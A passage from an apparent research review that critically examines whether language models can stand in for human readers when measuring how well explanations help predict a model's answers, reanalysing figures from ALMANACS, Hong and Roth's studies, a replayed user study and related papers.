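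If a news explanation has about four units, as in the paper's illustration, those 18 pairs give around 144 judgements by each student. By the same scaling from Klein and colleagues' simulations, the confidence interval for a pair of students would be roughly 0.3 wide, much larger than the differences of 0.07 and 0.09. Many of the judgements on news were also easy. Human annotators marked every unit as present in 74 of the 76 counterfactual articles, compared with only 52 of 90 counterfactuals in the medical task.

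Of the four tasks in the two studies, the model fell furthest below people on the medical one, which was also the only one on which people agreed strongly with each other. The samples are too small to read a pattern into this, but it is a reason not to assume that a model which matches people on a task where they often disagree will also match them where they usually agree.

The kappas also don't measure errors in an earlier step, in which GPT-4 Turbo splits each explanation into a list of units. The students checked the lists for 26 news explanations and 30 medical ones, and judged 96% of the news lists correct but only 57% of the medical ones. Of the 13 faulty medical lists, eight left something out, four included something wrong, and one did both. One list gave "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when the explanation had given it as a possible cause. The students and the model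 worked from the same lists, so they could agree on every unit even if the explanation didn't claim some of them.

In the September 2025 version, Limpijankit and colleagues reworded their claim about the model annotator. The introduction now describes its agreement with people as "comparable to agreement among human annotators". This is fair, since the model was above the human level on one task and below it on the other. The discussion in that version is less careful. It describes language models as "able to automate the human annotation steps", though it also mentions the errors in splitting medical explanations.

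They then used GPT-4 Turbo as the only annotator in a larger evaluation of three other models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3. The evaluation covered 50 explanations per task, with five counterfactuals each. Average precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 on news summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 on medical suggestions. The students had judged only texts by GPT-4 Turbo, so these scores depend on the assumption that GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people carries over to other models' explanations and responses.

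### Simulators newer than GPT-4

Both agreement studies tested OpenAI models from 2023, although the second appeared in 2025. Researchers have since moved to other simulators. Mayne and colleagues used five in 2026, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-4's kappas don't show how closely either of those models agrees with human simulators.

GPT-4 agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 did, and newer models may well agree more still, but one comparison doesn't establish a trend. A simulator can also become better at predicting the explained model without becoming better at predicting what people expect of it. Where people expect the wrong answer, a more accurate simulator will agree with them less. Hong and Roth's 2026 study provides more recent agreement rates.

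## Do models and humans agree on which explanations help?

Researchers usually run a simulation test to draw a conclusion about a kind of explanation, such as whether it helps readers predict the model at all. People and model simulators can agree on individual predictions but still lead researchers to different conclusions, so researchers have to compare those conclusions directly.

### What people and GPT-4 read in ALMANACS

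*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that tests whether explanations help a reader predict a language model's answers to yes/no questions on twelve topics related to AI safety. The reader is usually GPT-4, but the 2025 revision also compares GPT-4 with human readers.

One question describes Jason, who has a marketing degree, two years of experience and a disability from a spinal injury, and asks whether he would be a good fit for a marketing manager job. The questions have no objectively right answer, so readers can't predict well just by knowing the subject. Each question comes from a template with five interchangeable phrases, and some of the phrases appear only in the test.

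The reader sees ten example questions from the same template, chosen for their similarity to the new question. Each has the explained model's answer, expressed as its probability of answering "yes". The reader then predicts this probability for the new question. There are five conditions, which differ in what accompanies the ten examples:

- no explanation
- a rationalisation, in which the explained model justifies its answer in ordinary language
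- a contrasting example, which is a similar question that the explained model answered differently (Mills and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation)
- a salience list of the 25 words or word fragments with the most weight in the model's attention, the mechanism by which it combines information from different parts of a text
- a salience list from Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output

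The new question itself never comes with an explanation. Readers in ALMANACS have to find a general pattern in ten examples, whereas Chen and colleagues' simulators applied one explanation to a closely related question.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prediction and the answer. If the explained model's probability of "yes" is $y$ and the reader predicts $\tilde{y}$, then

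$$\text{KL} = y \ln\frac{y}{\tilde{y}} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}$$

Lower scores are better, and a perfect prediction scores zero. If $y$ is 0.8, a prediction of 0.65 scores 0.05, a prediction of 0.5 scores 0.19, and a prediction of 0.2 scores 0.83.

For the human comparison, ten college-educated labellers each worked 40 hours, at a cost of $320 per person. They responded to 1,848 prompts based on 375 questions from five of the topics. The model being explained was Flan-Alpaca, which has 3 billion parameters. The labellers saw the same ten examples as GPT-4 and were told to predict Flan-Alpaca's answer rather than give their own. GPT-4 had to write out its reasoning before its prediction, while the labellers entered only a number.

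Overall, no kind of explanation reliably improved the predictions of either people or GPT-4. On hiring decisions, however, rationalisations and salience lists helped people but made no difference to GPT-4. GPT-4 predicted better than people on almost every topic and in almost every condition.

### How much does a shared null result prove?

Mills and colleagues take the matching overall results as evidence for the benchmark. For both human and model readers, the 95% confidence interval for each explanation overlapped with the interval for no explanation. But requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict standard for finding an effect. If two averages are independent and equally precise, their intervals stop overlapping only when the averages differ by about 3.9 times the standard error of either one, whereas a conventional significance test requires a difference of about 2.8 times.

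There were almost five prompts per question, so most questions must have appeared in nearly every condition. A paired comparison of predictions on the same question with and without an explanation would therefore have been even more sensitive, because it would remove the variation from differences in question difficulty.

KL divergence can also hide an effect, because a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. If the explained model's probability of "yes" is 0.4, a labeller who enters 0.05 adds as much to the total as about 28 labellers who enter 0.5. Something similar seems to have happened when GPT-4 predicted the answers of Vicuna, the benchmark's other explained model. On questions about situational awareness, rationalisations raised GPT-4's average KL from 0.12 to 0.27 but left the average absolute difference between its predictions and the answers at 0.12, so the verdict on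 that topic depends on the measure used.

The shared result may be mainly due to the explanations themselves. In one salience list, the top items include "would", "choose", a question mark and a slash, which reveal little about how the model would answer a different question. One of Flan-Alpaca's rationalisations calls its answer "a reasonable and reasonable decision". If nobody could learn much from such explanations, people and GPT-4 would agree that they are unhelpful, even if they read them very differently. We could infer little from that agreement about whether they would agree on a good explanation. On the one topic where Mills and colleagues say that explanations did help people, GPT-4 gave a different verdict. That benefit could have appeared by chance, though, because four kinds of explanation and five topics gave 20 opportunities for one to appear.

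### Can GPT-4 use a good explanation?

Mills and colleagues tested GPT-4 on an artificial model whose behaviour they could explain exactly. The artificial model scores each of the five interchangeable phrases in a question, multiplies each score by a weight, and converts the sum into a probability of "yes". One explanation listed the weights and the scores of all the phrases that could appear in the examples. The other was qualitative and described which phrases mattered most and whether they made "yes" more or less likely.

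Both explanations improved GPT-4's predictions. Its KL was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with the qualitative one and 0.16 with the weights. Without an explanation, it did worse than a rule that always predicts the average answer (0.41).

Even so, the sample response that Mills and colleagues print for the weights explanation contains a serious mistake. GPT-4 calculates a weighted sum of −1.24 and converts it into a probability of 0.775. The correct conversion is about 0.22, so GPT-4 predicted a likely "yes" when its sum implied a likely "no". (The sum is also slightly wrong, since the products GPT-4 lists add up to −1.14.) In the sample response without any explanation, it predicted 0.25 for the same question. The average scores show that such mistakes can't have been typical, but a person with a calculator would be unlikely to make them.

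People did not take this test, though the labellers had to answer three qualifying questions. Mills and colleagues rewrote the explanations in these questions to make the task extremely simple. In one, the explained model's probability of "yes" was always 0.9 when the explanation described the first option as "significantly better" and 0.6 when it was "marginally better". Passing showed that the labellers could follow a simple rule, but it did not measure how much a good explanation improves human predictions, or whether GPT-4 improves by a similar amount.

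It is also hard to tell how GPT-4 used the real explanations. In three sample responses to a question about whether to take leftover food home or serve it to homeless teenagers, GPT-4 never mentions the explanations in its written reasoning. Yet it predicted 0.65 with rationalisations, 0.45 with salience lists and 0.35 with contrasting examples. Mills and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so the explanations probably affected the predictions in some way that the written reasoning doesn't show.

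### Does the benchmark tend to miss real effects?

Because GPT-4 predicted better than people, Mills and colleagues infer that ALMANACS is more likely to miss an effect that people would show than to show one that people wouldn't. This is plausible, since a reader who already predicts well has less to gain from an explanation. GPT-4's KL scores on the five topics in the human comparison allow a partial check of this inference.

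| Topic | No explanation | Rationalisation | Contrasting example | Attention list | Integrated Gradients list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from advanced AI | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Everyday disputes | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Harmful requests | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Hiring decisions | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Language models' goals | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

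Hiring decisions fit the inference well because GPT-4's predictions were already almost perfect without an explanation, so it could not have shown the benefit that people did. On the other four topics, it had plenty of room to improve, so a lack of room can't explain why the explanations made so little difference.

The labellers made predictions only about Flan-Alpaca. Vicuna's hiring decisions would have been a better test, because GPT-4's KL on them rose from 0.10 without an explanation to 0.13 with rationalisations. If rationalisations also helped people predict Vicuna's decisions, something else would have to account for the difference between people and GPT-4.

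Mills and colleagues also tried a weaker model as the reader. On three topics with Vicuna as the explained model, rationalisations reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's average KL from 0.15 to 0.12, but GPT-4's only from 0.09 to 0.08. The weaker simulator also had the larger raw gain in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. Both results support the inference that a test with a strong reader can miss an explanation's benefit. Such a test can also miss harm, since contrasting examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's KL from 0.15 to 0.18 and left GPT-4's at 0.09. If people are like GPT-3.5 Turbo in this respect, tests with GPT-4 would sometimes show no effect for explanations that make people's predictions worse.

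GPT-4's better predictions don't rule out false positives either. Mills and colleagues report their most notable success on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where GPT-4's KL fell from 0.19 to 0.15 with contrasting examples. The human comparison didn't include that topic, so it is unknown whether the examples would also help people. Mills and colleagues' inference is a good reason not to conclude from ALMANACS that an explanation is useless to people, but it gives no extra reason to trust a positive result. They recommend using the benchmark to supplement human predictors, not to replace them.

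### Replaying a user study with seven language models

ALMANACS compared people and GPT-4 on a new task, while *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a published user study with language models in place of the participants. The original study, by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023), compared counterfactual and causal explanations of an AI system's decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision (for example, that a driver would have been under the alcohol limit with one fewer drink), while a causal explanation describes what led to it. Half the conditions involved a familiar subject, alcohol limits for driving, and half an unfamiliar one, chemical safety.

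Participants did three tasks:

1. They read 16 cases with the system's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was.
2. They predicted the system's decisions on 16 new cases from the case information alone.
3. They rated their confidence in those predictions.

Each of the three tasks has three statistical results, one for the effect of familiarity, one for the effect of the kind of explanation, and one for the interaction between the two. Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, the best of the seven models, matched the human study on six of the nine results. Qwen matched all three results for prediction. All seven models did best on prediction and worst on confidence.

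Bombassei De Bona and colleagues conclude that language models can replicate most of the study's conclusions, but matching six out of nine isn't strong evidence for this. If each result had an even chance of matching by luck, a model would match at least six about 25% of the time, and the best of seven independent models would do so about 87% of the time. The true chance of a lucky match is probably lower, because a match also depended on how the averages compared. However, GPT-4o mini is one of three models whose answers only partly met the assumptions of the statistical test, and Bombassei De Bona and colleagues caution against strong conclusions about those three.

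Larger models did not consistently match people better. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 matched them much better than the 7-billion one, but the 8-billion version of Llama 3 did better than the 70-billion one. A researcher would have needed the human results to find the best stand-in.

### Memory and averaging

The results also depended on whether the models had memory. In one setting, each model kept its earlier cases and answers in the conversation, much as a participant would remember them. In the other, it handled most cases in isolation, so the researchers had to add the 16 cases from the first task to the prompt when asking for predictions, and keep each prediction in the context when asking for a confidence rating. Models with memory tended to match people better than those without it, but their performance varied more.

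Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also compared treating each model run as a separate participant with averaging several runs into one simulated participant. Averaging improved the match with the human study in 11 of 14 comparisons and made no difference in the other three.

Averaging several runs makes answers more stable, but it also lets the statistical test detect smaller differences. Whether a difference is significant depends partly on how much participants vary. If the runs vary independently, averaging four of them halves the spread between simulated participants, so a difference needs to be only half as large to reach significance. This makes it easier to match a human study that found an effect, but harder to match one that found none. Researchers choose how many runs to average, and nothing about real people determines that number.

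Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge two further reasons for caution. They replayed only one study, with two similar kinds of explanation, and the models may have seen its materials or results in their training data.

### Predicting behaviour and imitating ratings

In the replayed study, the prediction task has a correct answer, which is what the AI system decided. A model can match people's results on this task if explanations help it in the same conditions as they help people. The other two tasks, rating helpfulness and confidence, have no correct answer, so a model can only imitate what people tend to report. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest that confidence was the hardest to match because a language model's answer reflects the most probable response rather than the model's certainty.

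The task on which models best match humans also depends on whether the comparison uses statistical results or average scores. The models matched the human statistical results best on prediction, but Qwen's average scores were closer to the human ones on helpfulness than on prediction accuracy, especially for the unfamiliar subject. Qwen's accuracy was therefore not a reliable guide to how often people would predict correctly.

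Some researchers want to imitate ratings for their own sake. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses language models to simulate people's assessments of explanation quality, and claims only to replicate "some conclusions" of the original study. Chen and colleagues found that people's ratings barely correlate with simulation precision, so a language model could imitate the ratings perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether people can use an explanation to predict the explained model's outputs.

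### The missing human correlation for student models

Some researchers train a model to act as the reader, and a claim about how such models relate to people has been repeated more widely than the evidence supports. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained "student" models to predict the outputs of a "teacher" model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. During training, some students also received explanations in the form of highlighted words. The researchers withheld explanations at test time because an explanation can give away the teacher's answer. They measured the value of an explanation method by how much it improved the student's accuracy.

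Pruthi and colleagues also tested human students, dividing 30 crowdworkers into three groups. Each group saw one kind of highlighting on 40 reviews and then predicted the teacher's output on 20 new reviews without highlights. The teacher had misclassified half of the reviews, so a worker who judged each review's sentiment correctly would match the teacher only about half the time.

| Highlighted words | Average human accuracy | Average rank with a BERT-base student (1 is best) |
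|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the teacher's attention | 69% | 1.0 |
| Chosen by LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction | 68% | 7.0 |
| Chosen at random | 75% | 8.5 |

The ranks come from a comparison of ten conditions with one type of student, trained in one way. The workers who saw random highlights did best, but no difference between groups was statistically significant. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that explanations did not definitively help people. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) found no benefit either, even when participants could edit the inputs and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed.

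The human results don't establish a positive correlation with the automated ones, but with ten workers per group they are also too imprecise to contradict them. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore go a little too far in their 2022 discussion of this work when they describe the two sets of results as significantly different.

Pruthi and colleagues report one strong correlation, of −0.72, between the corruption of explanations and the accuracy of student models. They took highlights that people had made, removed a growing share of the marked words, and found that the student models became less accurate. This shows that the method can detect damaged explanations. Although people made the highlights, the correlation doesn't measure agreement with human judgement, because no human readers were involved.

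*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) cites Pruthi and colleagues for the idea that a trained model can approximate human understanding. It then refers to an "established positive correlation between Simulatability and human evaluation of explanation utility", and on that basis uses a trained model's scores to estimate how useful explanations are to people. The claim reappears in Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the paper as a chapter. Pruthi and colleagues did not establish this correlation in their experiments, and they recommend validating explanations with the intended users wherever possible.

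The procedure in Sun's chapter gives its trained model explanations at test time as well as during training, whereas Pruthi and colleagues deliberately gave them only during training. Evidence about one kind of model reader may not apply to another. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared trained students with prompted language models as judges and found weak or negative rank correlations between their scores for explanations that put feature attributions into template sentences. Even if Pruthi and colleagues had found a correlation with people, someone would still have to check whether it held for Sun's procedure.

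## Can explanations help model readers and not human ones?

Hong and Roth's first 2026 study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, seems to show that explanations can help model readers and not human ones. Explanations raised the average accuracy of two language models by about 0.30 and 0.15, but people's by only 0.02. However, the models could decline to predict while people had to guess, which accounts for much of the gap.

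### One task for people and language models

The models being explained were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Each answered yes/no questions from StrategyQA and gave two explanations, one that gave its reasoning before the answer and one written after it. Hong and Roth suspected that the measured benefit of an explanation depends on how researchers make the counterfactuals, so they compared seven sets of them.

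The three explained models each wrote one set, prompted to write a follow-up question whose answer they could confidently guess. In one such example from the participants' guidelines, a model says that Chinese is not commonly spoken in Brazil, and the follow-up question is about Portuguese. The other four sets each make one fixed kind of change, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation.

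| Change | Original question | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition flip: alter a condition so that the answer should reverse | Can Dustin Hoffman's Oscars replace the pins in a bowling alley? | Could they if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins? |
| Lexical substitution: swap a key term for a related one | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? |
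| Scalar adjustment: strengthen or weaken a word of degree | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
| Contextualisation: add background facts | Is this animal a good pet? | Given that it is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? |

All simulators first saw the original question, the explained model's answer and the counterfactual, and then saw the explanation as well. The weaker model simulator was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger was GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model.

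The human simulators were 28 student volunteers with advanced English, most of whom used language models frequently. They predicted only GPT-4's answers, on 50 original questions with seven counterfactuals each, and made 700 predictions in each phase. For every prediction they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, chose "yes" or "no", and gave their reasons in a sentence or two. Those who had no idea had to guess and choose the lowest confidence rating.

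### Only the models could abstain

The model simulators first indicated whether they could infer the answer. Hong and Roth counted each abstention as an error, so a model's accuracy rises whenever an explanation leads it to attempt more questions, even if it gets no better at the ones it attempts.

Their appendix has the figures needed to separate the two effects. The table below averages those figures for GPT-4's explanations over the seven sets and both kinds of explanation. Each cell gives the value without the explanation, then the value with it.

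| Simulator | Share of questions attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Accuracy with abstentions as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% → 100% | 0.614 → 0.634 | 0.614 → 0.634 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% → 84% | 0.837 → 0.858 | 0.442 → 0.743 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% → 82% | 0.841 → 0.867 | 0.550 → 0.723 |

The published average gains of 0.30 and 0.15 cover all three explained models, whereas people predicted only GPT-4. That difference doesn't explain the gap, because the model readers' gains for GPT-4 alone are 0.30 and 0.17. The abstentions explain much more of it, since on the questions they attempted, the model readers improved by 0.02 and 0.03, about as much as people did. This comparison may understate the benefit to the model readers, because the questions they attempted only after reading an explanation were probably harder.

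A fairer comparison would have made the models guess too. If they had answered the skipped questions by coin toss, their gains would have been about 0.15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.09 for GPT-4.1. If they had guessed as accurately on skipped questions as on attempted ones, the gains would have been the 0.02 and 0.03 given above. The true gains probably lie between these values, so the models may still have gained more than people did, but by much less than the published figures suggest.

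Some rows in the appendix contain mistakes. In one, GPT-3.5 Turbo is listed as attempting 69.8% of the questions but answering 72.7% of all questions correctly, which is impossible. The coin-toss estimates don't depend on these rows. The internally consistent rows for model-written questions and reasoning given before the answer yield almost the same gains, 0.14 and 0.09.

Mayne and colleagues had their model simulators make a prediction for every item. They used different questions and studied explanations from different models, but their raw gains were similar to the coin-toss estimate for GPT-4.1 and far below 0.30. Their work also shows how easily a result about models can be presented as a claim about people. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say their metric is based on whether explanations "help people predict" a model's behaviour, but the readers whose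 accuracy they report were language models.

The same scoring rule would have produced a large gain for people. Suppose they had been allowed to abstain and had attempted 60% of questions without explanations and 90% with them, at the accuracies they actually achieved. Their overall accuracy would have risen from 0.37 to 0.57, although their accuracy on the questions they attempted would hardly have changed.

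### How certain is the human gain?

According to the breakdown by type of counterfactual, people were right on 430 of 700 predictions without explanations and 445 with them. If the two sets of predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy would run from about −0.03 to 0.07, so the explanations could have slightly improved accuracy, had no effect or slightly reduced it.

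That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the same people saw the same questions in both phases. In a paired comparison, significance depends on how many predictions changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. A net improvement of 15 would be statistically significant if fewer than about 60 predictions changed in total (for example, 36 corrected and 21 made wrong), but not if 100 changed. Hong and Roth don't report the number, but they describe participants who abandoned correct predictions after reading an explanation.

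Other features of the design make the gain less certain. Each original question had seven counterfactuals and each volunteer made about 25 predictions per phase, so the 700 predictions aren't independent. The phase with explanations always came second, so people may have improved simply because they thought about each question again. No group saw the questions twice without explanations.

In their abstract, Hong and Roth claim that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and models. This is too strong for people, whose accuracy rose on five of the seven sets, stayed the same on one and fell on another. The largest change was six predictions out of 100. Hong and Roth later describe the human results more accurately as "modest and uneven improvements".

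### More confidence, almost the same accuracy

People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they were given explanations. The higher score falls between "confident" and "very confident", yet they still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

Explanations led GPT-3.5 Turbo to attempt 31 percentage points more questions but barely changed its accuracy on the ones it attempted. In this respect, people and models may have responded to explanations in much the same way. But under the scoring rule, the models' greater willingness to predict raised their measured accuracy, while people's confidence was measured separately.

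Greater confidence is harmless if accuracy rises with it, as it did in *LLM4Trust* (2026). Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But the volunteers were looking for the correct answer, so an explanation could help by making a sound argument for it. To predict another model's answer, a reader also has to anticipate its mistakes and inconsistencies, and a convincing argument may not help much with that. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which users overestimated the accuracy of language models when they saw the models' default explanations.

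### Agreement by type of counterfactual

The models and people often made different predictions. In the main text, Hong and Roth report that "the LLM judge" matched people's predictions on 60.1% of items without explanations and 59.1% with them. The appendix breakdown shows that these are averages for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.1 averaged 56.6% both with and without explanations.

| Counterfactuals | People's accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with people | GPT-4.1's agreement with people |
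|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.54 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| Presupposition flip | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.34 → 0.60 |
| Contextualisation | 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.66 → 0.48 |
| Lexical substitution | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
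| Scalar adjustment | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.72 → 0.52 |

An agreement of 0.60 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.2 if both simulators predict "yes" half the time. That is lower than Chen and colleagues found for either of their model simulators on the same dataset, but their simulators could abstain and their counterfactuals were different. Hong and Roth don't report how often two people agreed, so it is unclear whether the models matched people less well than another person would or the task left a lot of room for disagreement.

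On presupposition flips, GPT-3.5 Turbo and people agreed less often than they would have by chance. People were also right less than half the time, so they must have had an expectation about these questions that GPT-4 often contradicted. The Oscars question shows why this can happen. The counterfactual fixes the problems with the statuettes' shape and weight that GPT-4's explanation mentions, but not their different purpose or the damage they would suffer, so a reader could justify either answer.

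The average for GPT-4.1 obscures large changes in opposite directions. With explanations, GPT-4.1 agreed with people more on presupposition flips and all the model-written sets, and less on the other three. Each figure comes from only about 50 items, so a change of 0.10 could easily be chance, but a change of 0.26 is less likely to be.

The reported 48% agreement between GPT-4.1 and people is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With explanations, people were right on 82% of contextualised questions, and so was GPT-4.1 in the full evaluation. Two simulators with that accuracy on the same yes/no items must agree on at least 64% of them. GPT-4.1 may have done much worse on the items that people saw, or the agreement calculation may have counted its abstentions as disagreements. Either way, the figures for GPT-4.1 are weak evidence about how a strong model differs from people.

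### What people did with the explanations

Hong and Roth picked out four patterns from the written reasons. They chose cases to illustrate the patterns and don't report how common each one was.

Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. One participant read that the National School Lunch Program offers free or cheaper lunches to eligible students and concluded that few American students are guaranteed lunch at school. Chen and colleagues wanted their simulators to read explanations much as this participant did.

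When the counterfactual was almost the same as the original question, participants often predicted the same answer, and the explanation then confirmed what they already thought. One participant wrote that the explanation "further support[s] the answer" with a detail about the National Zoo in Washington, which does not currently house harbour seals. Such explanations could raise participants' confidence without changing their predictions.

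When a question changed a condition, the explanation often did not cover the change. One participant read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align" and was then unsure what the explained model would answer under different conditions.

In the last pattern, a plausible detail led participants to predict incorrectly. One explanation compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the explained model would judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine the model's answer.

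The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. The guidelines list "same conditions, same answer" and "opposite conditions, opposite answer" as examples of typical reasoning for the first phase. They also describe the explanation in the second phase as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", when it was about the original one. The explanations ended with the original answer, in a phrase such as "So the answer is no." Anyone who took the guidelines literally would have copied that answer with great confidence. The interface described the explanation only as the robot's reasoning, so it is hard to know how many people made this mistake.

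### Repeating the first answer

A simulator is *anchoring* when it predicts the explained model's original answer again. For the models, Hong and Roth measured the share of predictions that matched the original answer and how much adding the explanation changed that share.

For GPT-4's explanations, anchoring fell by an average of about 6 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 in GPT-4.1. When GPT-4's original answer had been wrong, the fall averaged 25 points for both models on model-written counterfactuals but was close to zero on presupposition flips.

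Hong and Roth treat anchoring on a wrong answer as clearly undesirable. But the simulator's task is to predict the explained model's answers, and a model that is wrong about one question may well make the same mistake on a related one. Less anchoring is an improvement only if the predictions match the explained model's answers more often as a result. Anchoring could also decrease because the simulator has detected the mistake and now predicts the true answer.

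The reduction also varied with the model being explained. When Llama 3.3 answered wrongly and then justified its answer, the explanations reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's anchoring on model-written questions by about 30 points but increased GPT-4.1's by 3 to 4 points. The figures for GPT-3.5 as the model being explained are less reliable, because several rows are identical to those for GPT-4, which looks like a copying error.

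There is no equivalent measurement for people, but their accuracy is indirect evidence. In the full dataset, the explained models repeated their original answer on about 60% to 65% of contextualised, lexical and scalar counterfactuals, and on 47% to 50% of the others. Without explanations, people were right on 76% to 82% of the first group and 36% to 58% of the second. We would expect this gap if people tended to predict that a model would repeat its original answer, though the first group may have been easier.

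On the three model-written sets, where the models' anchoring fell most, people's accuracy changed by −0.02, 0.01 and 0. If people do anchor, the explanations did not help them on those questions. Comparing anchoring itself would require the human predictions for each item. It would be risky to assume that the models share people's biases here. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), GPT-4o failed to reproduce the biases of human participants and introduced its own, so the simulation and the human experiment led to different findings.

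### A second study without human readers

Later in 2026, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared explanation formats using a newer model as the simulator and no human participants. The explained models were three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each of the 1,204 counterfactuals was another question about the same passage. The simulator had to predict whether the explained model would label the question unanswerable and, if not, what short answer it would give.

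The explained model produced two kinds of explanation itself, either by reasoning step by step before answering or by justifying its answer afterwards. The others came from MExGen, a method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. Hong and Roth inserted the most influential sentence, word or both into a template, or had GPT-4o mini rewrite the result as fluent prose. The table shows how many percentage points each format added to the share of exactly correct predictions about one explained model, Llama 3 8B.

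| Explanation | GPT-5 mini as simulator | DeepSeek-R1 as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning was the most useful format for both simulators, whereas in the earlier study, explanations written after the answer were slightly more useful to the models than reasoning written before it. The influential sentence was more than four times as useful to GPT-5 mini as to DeepSeek-R1. The two simulators gave exactly the same prediction on 53% of items with step-by-step reasoning, but on only 14% with fluent rewriting. If two language models can benefit so differently from the same text, neither model's result is a safe estimate of how much the text would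 help people.

The setup also makes it hard to tell what the simulator learned from the explanations. The printed prompts include both questions and the original answer, but not the Wikipedia passage. A quoted sentence or a chain of reasoning could therefore give the simulator facts about the passage that it would otherwise lack. Hong and Roth tested this by giving GPT-5 mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. The average gain was 19.6 points, compared with 21.5 when the reasoning came from the model being predicted. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and less from information about the model being predicted.

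More accurate information about the passage can even make a prediction worse. In one counterfactual, the question was who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. According to the reasoning, El Temür supposedly killed a different man, Kusala. After reading this, GPT-5 mini sensibly changed its prediction from "El Temür" to unanswerable. The new prediction was wrong, because the explained model had answered "El Temür".

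People might rank the formats differently. They could find the fluent version easier to read than a template, or they might also learn more from a complete sentence. Hong and Roth justify their choice of simulator by citing research in which language models approximated human judgements, but acknowledge that it is an open question how closely a model's predictions reflect human thinking. *ConSim* (2025) offers a similar justification, citing the replayed user study by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues.

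*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six reasoning formats with people on a related task, finding errors in a model's output rather than predicting its next answer. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step reasoning was better for checking the output. With the formats they preferred, participants more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to verify the reasoning.

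## Can a model simulator score well without using the explanation?

A simulator can often predict a model's answer by working out the right answer itself, because a good model is usually right. Its *task prior* is what it knows about the right answer before it reads any explanation. A strong task prior can produce a high score even if the explanation is useless. *ConSim* reported signs of this in 2025, and a replication in September 2026 examined the problem in detail.

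### Learning about a classifier from examples

In *ConSim*, the model being explained is a classifier, which sorts texts into fixed classes. One classifier, for example, predicts people's professions from short biographies. The explanations are *concept-based*. A mathematical method splits the classifier's internal activity into components called concepts, and the researchers describe each concept by the words that activate it most, such as "attorney", "lawyer" and "counsel". The explanation also shows how strongly each concept counts for or against a class.

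The simulator, usually GPT-4o mini, goes through three phases:

1. It reads a description of the task, in some conditions with the concepts that matter for each class.
2. In most conditions, it sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts. These come without explanations, because a concept such as "lawyer" would give the output away.

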